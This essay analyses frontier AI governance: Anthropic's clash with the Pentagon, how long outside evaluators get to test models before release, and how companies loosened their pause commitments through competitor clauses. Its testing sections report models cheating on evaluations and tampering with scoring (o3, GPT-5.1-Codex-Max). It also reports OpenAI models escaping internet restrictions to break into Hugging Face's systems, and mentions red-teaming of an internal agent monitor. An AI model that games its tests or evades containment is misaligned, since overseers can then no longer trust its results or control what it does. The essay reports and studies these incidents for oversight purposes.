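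Anthropic's sworn estimate put the worst case for 2026 at "multiple billions" of dollars. If that means at least $2 billion, it was at least 20 times the most that the defense agreement could bring in an average year. The estimate is the company's own, and the worst case didn't happen.

The rule that contractors can't use Claude in work for the department is the hardest part to classify. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends the rule. It argues that a vendor able to withhold or change critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. This is a sensible reason for the department to be careful about what goes into its weapons, including through subcontractors, but it doesn't justify stopping the Treasury from using Claude or forbidding a contractor from using it in an unrelated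 business.

The ban on all business with Anthropic soon had little effect. SpaceX, a Pentagon contractor and the owner of xAI, has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing capacity worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, IBTimes UK reports. Either side can cancel the deal after an initial period, but Hegseth's announcement would have prohibited it entirely.

In the three-firm example, state punishment is part of the outside push, separate from the losses that grow as rivals drop the restriction. Anthropic's experience therefore provides little evidence about whether competition alone makes a restriction too expensive to keep.

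### What could other companies infer?

Lin thought that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably to warn other AI companies and defense contractors. The appeals ruling strengthened the warning. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider would now count as a risk if it said it would cut off service over unpaid bills.

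A company could draw several lessons from this, and they don't all favor giving in. If Lin is right about the motive, it may be safer to refuse quietly than in public. If the D.C. Circuit is right, refusing quietly wouldn't protect the company, because refusing the term is enough to bring the same treatment. A company with little government revenue and a model that officials badly want might conclude that it could survive that treatment, but a smaller firm that depends on defense contracts could hardly take the risk.

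The evidence that the punishment changed any rival's rules is weak. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's term before the ultimatum. OpenAI had already agreed by then to expand its Pentagon contract, so the threat may have hurried its classified deal without causing it. Google and the other companies that reached classified agreements by May had seen what happened to Anthropic, and fear could have influenced them. But the department had been demanding the same term since January, and nothing in Google's public reasons suggests fear.

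The clearest reactions came from contractors, who stopped using Claude, and from trade associations, which told the courts that their members feared similar treatment. In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about AI. The people and groups who filed these briefs were alarmed, but they were supporting Anthropic and mostly predicting harm. None of this is evidence that an AI developer dropped a restriction.

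OpenAI's later conduct suggests otherwise. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 8 July OpenAI published national security principles stating that its defense contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost its contract over the same two subjects, but OpenAI evidently didn't conclude that mentioning them was too dangerous. However, OpenAI had already accepted the "any lawful use" term, so other companies could reasonably infer that the department will tolerate limits on surveillance and weapons as long as the government decides what is lawful.

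## Did safety testing before release get shorter across the industry?

The evidence shows that testing time fell sharply at OpenAI between 2023 and 2024. It doesn't show the same drop at OpenAI's rivals, partly because they published so little about how long they tested their earlier models. No customer ordered AI companies to test faster, so if testing windows shrank, the most likely reason is the advantage of releasing first, which mattered little in the military contracts.

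### What testers do with their time

One of the most detailed records of a testing window comes from METR, which tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over two weeks in November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development) on 4 November. The next day it got access to the model's written reasoning and sent OpenAI questions about the model's training. A newer checkpoint arrived on 7 November, and on 11 November METR learned that this was the final one. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected most of its published results after that, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

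METR estimated the length of the software tasks that the model could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a task takes a skilled person. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff read them and judged that 14 were. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Staff also identified seven faulty tasks, and excluding them would have raised the estimate back to 3 hours 28 minutes. Neither correction changed METR's conclusion that the model posed little risk of the kinds METR studied, but each moved the estimate by more than a quarter and required people to look closely at individual runs.

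Testers also need many attempts, because a model may do something dangerous only rarely. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In the model's system card, a developer's report on its tests and safeguards, OpenAI said o3 had tried to cheat in roughly 1% of METR's task attempts. If every attempt carried a 1% chance, testers would have about a 40% chance of seeing the behavior at least once in 50 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. But the rate depended on the task. On one that involved speeding up code for a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments. So testers also have to find the tasks on which a fault is common.

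Evaluators with three weeks or less to test a model usually can't design new tests, build tools suited to the model or repeat tests that failed, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). METR had this problem with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024. Small changes to METR's set-up raised the models' scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR couldn't put a confident upper limit on what the models could do before its access ended.

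A fault that testers find late is also harder to fix. A developer with two months left can retrain the model, but one that plans to launch in a few days can only add a filter, postpone the launch or release the model anyway. A long testing window has a drawback too, because the version that testers receive a month before launch may differ significantly from the one the developer releases.

### What to measure besides days

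The number of days is a poor measure of safety testing unless we also know how many people worked on the test, what resources they had and whether they tested the final model. Two testers with twenty days have less working time than ten testers with five. They may also have less computing power, and they may spend some of their days on a version that the developer then replaces.

Charnock and colleagues treat the depth of access and the information testers receive as separate from time. With black-box access, testers can only send requests to the model and read its output. Grey-box access lets them see some of its internal data or train it further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that its safety training hides. White-box access opens all its internal workings. Testers also need information from the developer because they can't check everything themselves. For example,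 METR relied on OpenAI's assurances, without verifying them, that the company had not trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to conceal its reasoning and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results.

The power to delay a release may matter more than any of these, and no outside tester of these models is known to have it. METR's agreement gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR said OpenAI had informally agreed to check only for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. Even so, METR warned readers not to treat the test as robust formal oversight. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British AI safety institutes, likewise described their findings on OpenAI's o1 as preliminary and as a partial assessment.

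The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most kinds of risk and most test methods.

### OpenAI from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which relays a Financial Times report. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), drawing on the same report, adds that testers found some of the model's worrying abilities only after two months. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 but didn't state how long each had access. The six-month figure covers the whole testing effort, while many later figures cover one evaluator's part, so comparing them directly exaggerates the fall in testing time.

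The next well-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that testers had squeezed the main tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. Three people said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

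A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that they were done in a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found something alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This answers part of the criticism, because OpenAI could have responded to a bad result without missing its launch date. But the fallback would have helped only if one week was long enough to find the problem. OpenAI said afterwards that it would allow more time in future.

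Outside red-teamers had much longer with GPT-4o. They tested successive versions from early March, about two and a half months before the launch, until late June. So "one week" and "over two months" both accurately describe testing of the same model. The week matters more for catastrophic risk because it covered the tests that OpenAI's own framework required.

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, and several other journalists repeated the claim, but they all relied on the Financial Times article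 and its anonymous sources.

The sources also described less thorough tests. OpenAI had promised to train models further on specialized data, for example in biology, to see how dangerous someone could make them. The Financial Times reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. A former employee criticized the company for testing checkpoints instead of the final version, though OpenAI said the two were almost identical.

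Outside evaluators' statements partly support the Financial Times report. METR had access to o1-preview for six days in September 2024 and, it noted in February 2025, received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before release. It had longer with o3, 15 days according to OpenAI and three weeks according to METR. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR still said it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time" with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. The Financial Times' sources may have had less time than METR or been describing tests of a particular version.

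Testing times then rose. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before its release on 7 August, and spent three weeks evaluating it. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that OpenAI had given outside evaluators far more access than usual, which allowed a more meaningful test (quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*). OpenAI also supplied some internal results and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. METR later had two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Testing times after 2023 therefore rose and fell rather than declining steadily.

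OpenAI's main defense is that automated tests take less time. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The time savings are plausible for work that computers can do in parallel, such as running 300 attempts at once, but less convincing for interpreting the results. METR's monitor had caught 95% of known cheating in an earlier set of runs, but nearly half of the runs it flagged for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were false alarms, which staff had to rule out by hand. Automation also can't explain why OpenAI would test fewer models with specialized training.

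### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the fullest collection of published testing times. It runs to April 2026 and covers only models whose testing times were disclosed. Claude did the initial research and miclchen spot-checked it, so it may contain errors. The table lists one outside tester for each of ten models.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time with the model |
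|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
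| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Outside testers have often had less time with Anthropic's models than with OpenAI's. The British institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 only seven days before its launch, which Anthropic called "fairly short notice". For Claude Opus 4.6, the institute had three working days and its American counterpart had one week. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. Apollo concluded that the experiments it wanted would take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February without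 a formal assessment from Apollo.

These figures don't establish that Anthropic's testing got shorter. Its first entry in the collection, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is already about a week, and no earlier Claude model has a published figure. The three working days for Opus 4.6 may be the start of a decline or just one rushed launch. Anthropic also tests its models internally, and outsiders know much less about how long that takes.

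There is even less information about the other three companies. The only testing period Google has stated is "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. The collection has no figure for Meta or xAI, although METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access.

The evidence shows that OpenAI sped up its testing after 2023 and that Anthropic has given testers little time since at least early 2025. It doesn't show that one company shortened its testing and others followed. In February 2025, METR had about a week with both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, two months before the Financial Times drew attention to OpenAI's rushed testing.

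Competition may still explain why OpenAI hurried. The Financial Times' sources said that the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. But they were describing a race to release models, and no rival is known to have cut its testing first. OpenAI also had no published minimum testing period, and the six months for GPT-4 were only its practice. This fits the model by Choi and colleagues better than it fits the idea that OpenAI was matching a rival's cuts. In that model, a firm releases early because it fears that a rival is about to.

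A less worrying explanation for shorter testing is that companies now release models more often, and many are small improvements on the last one. A company that spends two weeks testing each of six models a year does less testing in total than one that spends 26 weeks on a single model, but each of the six may need less. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it mainly asked whether the model was a modest step beyond GPT-5, which it had already studied. Charnock and colleagues also think that simpler testing may be enough for a minor update. But somebody has to know in advance that an update is minor, and a short test is likely to miss a surprising new ability.

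### Missing and late safety reports

Several companies have released models before publishing their safety results. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch. OpenAI also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was "not a frontier model" and wouldn't get one.

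In mid-April 2025, Google still had not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the best model available. Fortune said this broke promises Google had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August.

These cases come closer to an industry-wide pattern than the testing times do, because three competitors released important models without timely reports within about a year and a half. But they are evidence about disclosure, not about the length of testing. OpenAI tested GPT-4o before launch, though hurriedly, and published the results later. A company can also publish a detailed report on launch day after a very short test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. Late reports make it harder for outsiders to know how long a company tested its model, which is partly why there is so little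 evidence on rivals.

It isn't clear that the companies were copying each other here either. OpenAI's late report on GPT-4o came first, and Google would have known that OpenAI suffered little for it. But the two companies gave different accounts of what they owed the public. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a report, which is an argument about what the promise covered, while Google hadn't published its report yet.

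The debate about scope returned in 2026, when a forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without running separate safety tests on it. The post treats Pro as a separate model because it costs much more than GPT-5.4 and OpenAI lists it separately. If Pro is only a more expensive way of running the same model, the standard version's tests cover some of the risk but not all of it, because a model's results can depend heavily on the set-up, as METR's work shows.

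### Testing and release in 2026

Anthropic restricted early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. These limits on two of the most powerful models of 2026 are a reason to doubt that release practices only became looser. A staged release can work as a longer test, since selected users try the actual product while the company can still change it or stop the wider launch. But customers use a model for their own work and don't systematically search for hidden abilities. They also use it with its safeguards on, whereas testers often need them off to find out what the model can do. Early access for customers can't replace a testing window, though it can catch faults that testers missed.

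Governments have tested some models before release, including o1, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the published testing periods for the two Claude models were about a week or less. Some people want a legal minimum. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, proposed a "minimum testing period" in April 2025 so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on American aviation regulation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A binding minimum would remove much of the advantage of rushing if it also covered access and staff. Without those requirements, a company could comply by giving two people a month with an early version of the model.

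In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A longer test between training and release wouldn't have prevented this, because the harm happened before the models were released. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators still test models remotely and shortly before release.

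METR has tried working inside the companies. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they handed substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Both companies have since promised to host outside evaluators. The six days at OpenAI suggest that working on site won't help evaluators much unless they can also use the model and see the data.

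## How did promises to pause or hold back dangerous models weaken?

A safety test protects people only if the company has to act on a bad result. Early safety frameworks therefore promised that if a model reached a stated level of danger, the company would not train it further or release it until particular safeguards existed. Since late 2024, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta have all narrowed such promises or made them depend on what rivals do. Some have openly cited rivals' behavior when changing these promises, though none cited a rival's policy change when it dropped a military ban.

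### How the promise worked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, contains one of the most detailed of these promises. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had to test a model fully if the model was a large step beyond the last fully tested one, or if six months of improvements had built up. Unless Anthropic had strong evidence that the model lacked this ability, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

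A model that crossed the threshold needed stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included protection against persistent attempts at misuse and enough security to stop most thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use a stopgap of equal strength, such as blocking certain answers. If no stopgap worked, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security was good enough.

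The promise to pause training had gaps. Anthropic could resume training after meeting only the security half of ASL-3, so it could have kept developing a model that it couldn't safely release. It expected to require ASL-4 for more dangerous models but never specified most of ASL-4's requirements.

Other companies' promises were no firmer. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on whether the company would halt development if its safeguards fell short, and the highest score was 50%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its highest danger level but didn't mention withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

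Anthropic had also made smaller changes before 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full tests from three months to six, because the shorter one had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. Anthropic didn't mention rivals in explaining any of these changes. They look more like adjustments made after using the rules, though the insider change also made ASL-3 easier to meet just when Anthropic needed to meet it.

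### Exceptions for careless rivals

A competitor clause lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a very narrow one. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it applied in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer that passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned, in a passage quoted by Stelling and colleagues, that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

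Google and OpenAI followed within six months. In February 2025, Google described some measures in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. On 15 April, OpenAI published a new Preparedness Framework with a similar clause.

| | What triggers it | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
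| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions | "Extreme emergency" only |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | Not adopt some of its own | None listed |
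| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its required safeguards | Confirm the facts, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest. If it lowers its safeguards, it has to tell the public and keep them stronger than those of the rival it cites. Anthropic's 2024 clause set no such minimum. But each company judges for itself whether its conditions are met, and it may have to guess, because rivals publish so little about their safeguards.

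No company is publicly known to have invoked a competitor clause. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

OpenAI changed its limits on release at the same time. It had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The first change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new "high" level describes what a model can do before OpenAI adds them.

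### Dangers that no longer hold up a release

In its 2025 revision, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it tests for before releasing a model. Until then, a model could in principle have failed those tests and stayed unreleased because it was too good at manipulating people. OpenAI now relies on its terms of service, which restrict use in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release.

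Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that detects AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher outside OpenAI defended it, arguing that testers struggle to measure manipulation before release and that it is a vaguer danger than help with a biological weapon. He has a point about measurement, since a lab test can't easily predict whether a chatbot will swing an election. But a rule in the terms of service works only if OpenAI notices someone breaking it, and by then the propaganda may already have spread.

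Anthropic had never made persuasion one of its thresholds because it considered the ability too poorly understood. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list, the list became more like Anthropic's, but Anthropic hadn't loosened anything for OpenAI to match. More likely, both companies had the same difficulty testing for persuasion.

Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that could "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it had listed. If a rival had already released a model that could help someone plan a cyberattack on a power grid, a Meta model with the same ability would not uniquely enable the attack, so Meta could continue developing it. This condition has much the same effect as a competitor clause, except that Meta doesn't have to announce when it uses it. The unannounced edit of March 2025 similarly excluded models that merely match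 the best available.

xAI had made such a hedged promise that it had little to weaken.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, split the old commitments into what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to take the industry-wide steps on its own.

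| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model too dangerous for existing safeguards | Withdraw it and pause training | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required at the highest AI research threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Model that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Written case that the risks are acceptable | Threshold removed |
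| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Public account of overall risk | Not required in this form | Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic did not lower any existing protections, and it promised to keep ASL-3. It also added duties. The new Risk Reports cover every public model and some that Anthropic uses only internally, and they must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic proceeds largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security and other safety work, which Anthropic calls public targets and "not hard commitments".

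Outside experts have to review a Risk Report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version; otherwise, Anthropic mostly evaluates itself.

Three promises about competitors remain. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can show that the risk is contained and Anthropic can't. If a single competitor has found a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

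Anthropic's two promises to delay don't cover the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are within a few months of each other, and only one of the rivals is careful. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe.

On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it removed the threshold for that ability from its policy. Crossing the threshold would not necessarily have forced an immediate pause. It required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about the model's risks, and Anthropic had just published a report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6. A pause was more likely at the higher thresholds, where the old policy called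 for safeguards that Anthropic doubted it could build alone.

### Would one company's pause make the world safer?

Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

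Anthropic also thought parts of the old policy had worked badly. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove it was high either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and better models had arrived by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to persuade many people. It also cited the political climate and a RAND report that called the highest level of security against state hackers "currently not possible".

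Williams and Freund, who write for GovAI, an AI policy research organization, add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause. They disliked version 3.0 at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept, and they value the new reports. But they think a real pause would have been a credible warning and might have moved governments to act. A report in which a company admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release is unlikely to have that effect.

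The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, argues in *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives all companies more reason to loosen their commitments again. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race among them. He told Axios that they had spent years stalling the regulation that could have bound them all.

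Anthropic is right that a pause by one company can't contain the danger from the others, but that doesn't mean the pause would achieve nothing or make things worse. In Gan's model, when one lab nearly halts, the risk falls substantially, partly because its rivals slow down too. Anthropic evidently expects its rivals not to slow down. If it is right, the case for pausing alone is much weaker, but the only evidence it gave is the general state of competition and politics.

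Williams and Freund point out that the collective action argument also gives Anthropic a strong reason to seek binding rules for everyone, and they thought it was doing less to seek them than the argument called for. They also suggested promises that a company could keep whatever its rivals did, such as having a minimum number of staff work on the Roadmap's goals or requiring board approval before releasing very capable models. Neither would put Anthropic months behind a competitor, so the collective action argument can't explain why it left them out.

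### The July index and later revisions

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios.

For one index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public policies, research and disclosures, along with a survey that five companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C. Anthropic could drop its pause promise and still come first because the index also covers many other things.

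The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, but the published frameworks support its finding for all four companies. Still, "weakened or eliminated" covers quite different changes. Anthropic withdrew a general promise, while OpenAI kept its promise to halt and added an exception. The grades also don't show whether any of the four copied another. xAI got a failing grade, so its absence from the list of four doesn't mean its policy is stronger.

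Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July, tightening it in some ways and loosening it in others. In April it stated that it could still pause when none of its promises required it to, and it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in other cases too. This makes a pause sound more likely but doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything.

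Version 3.4 also changed who sees the fully unredacted Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The same version clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If AI tools doubled the pace researchers would otherwise manage, but a chip shortage cancelled out the gain, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasoned that progress might then simply continue at its existing rate, and the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. This reasoning is coherent, but it means a model could be doing a great deal of AI research before the threshold applied.

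In August, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework. It wasn't responding to a rival's move, so if the new rules are stricter, the reason will be OpenAI's own experience. The announcement alone doesn't show whether they will be stricter.

### A reason or a justification?

When a company names its rivals as the reason for a change, that is some evidence of competitive pressure, but weaker evidence that the company was matching them, because it might have made the change anyway. Companies also have an interest in giving this reason, since blaming careless competitors sounds better than admitting that a promise had become hard to keep.

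If Anthropic weakened its promise to pause only because of rivals, it should have kept the promise wherever rivals didn't matter. It partly did, since it still promises to delay when it has a clear lead. This suggests that its argument about rivals is more than an excuse.

But the old policy already had a competitor clause for the situation Anthropic described. Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the clause if a careless rival appeared, so fear of rivals can't by itself explain why it dropped the promise before that happened. The ambiguous thresholds and the doubts about ever meeting ASL-4 explain more of the decision. Anthropic found both problems by using its own rules. Fear of rivals also can't explain why radiological and nuclear weapons disappeared from the policy, a change for which Anthropic gave no reason.

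The rewrite also made the clause's conditions look less important, because a company that can rewrite its framework at any time can avoid them. Anthropic could have used the 2024 clause only if a rival was at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it needed only its own board's approval, after consulting the Trust, to replace the whole policy.

The clauses themselves are more likely to have been copied. Anthropic published its broad version in October 2024, Google made its measures conditional in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause that April. This order is consistent with copying, all the texts were public, and many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. OpenAI may well have been more willing to include such a clause because Anthropic, which was known for caution, already had one. But a careful lawyer at any of these companies could have thought of the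 same exception, and none of the companies is known to have credited another with the idea. OpenAI also set stricter conditions than Anthropic had, so if it did copy the clause, it improved it.

Version 3.0 is too recent for another company to have clearly followed it. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding comparable reports. The July index named three other companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but their known changes came about a year before version 3.0, so they can't have been a response to it.

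### If every company has a competitor clause

Three hypothetical companies, Doyle, Egan and Frost, each have a competitor clause and safeguards that stop 95% of dangerous requests. Frost then gets a new owner, who ignores its framework and releases a powerful model with safeguards that stop only 60%.

If the clauses set no minimum, like Anthropic's in 2024, Doyle can lower its safeguards as far as it likes. If Doyle goes to 50%, Egan can cite Doyle instead of Frost and go to 40%, and Frost can then cite Egan to go lower still. The clauses keep allowing cuts until no safeguards remain.

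If the clauses follow OpenAI's, Doyle and Egan must remain more protective than the rival they cite, so each can cut its safeguards to 61% but not to 60%. Frost can't use its own clause because no company is less careful. The cuts therefore stop, but Doyle and Egan have given up most of the difference between themselves and the least careful company. If Frost's owner later cuts its safeguards to 30%, Doyle and Egan can cut theirs to 31%.

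OpenAI's other condition, that the change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, could prevent much of this, depending on what level of risk each company uses for comparison. Suppose Frost's release has raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 2%, and every other company considers an increase of one tenth too small to matter. If five of them lower their safeguards one after another, and each raises the existing risk by a tenth, the chance reaches about 3.2%. Together they have raised the risk by 61%, although each stayed within its limit.

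A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards in response to what a rival is about to do is even more dangerous, because a false rumor can trigger it. If a company wrongly hears that a rival is preparing a careless release, it can lower its safeguards first. The rival then faces a competitor that really is careless, and can lower its own safeguards too. Requiring proof that the rival has acted, as OpenAI does, prevents this particular mistake.

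Competitor clauses can also discourage a company from being the first to weaken its safeguards. Shops that promise to match any lower price give their rivals less reason to cut prices, since the cut won't win many customers. Similarly, Frost's owner might not weaken its safeguards if Doyle and Egan would immediately do the same. This works only if the owner wants an advantage over competitors, not if it simply wants to save money or dislikes safeguards.

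Anthropic's 2026 approach changes the starting point. Under the 2024 clause, three careful companies would all keep strong safeguards until one of them stopped. Under the 2026 approach, each would promise the strongest safeguards only when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that every competitor is equally careful. If the three are level and none has published enough to convince the others, all of them can stay at the lower standard without breaking a promise.

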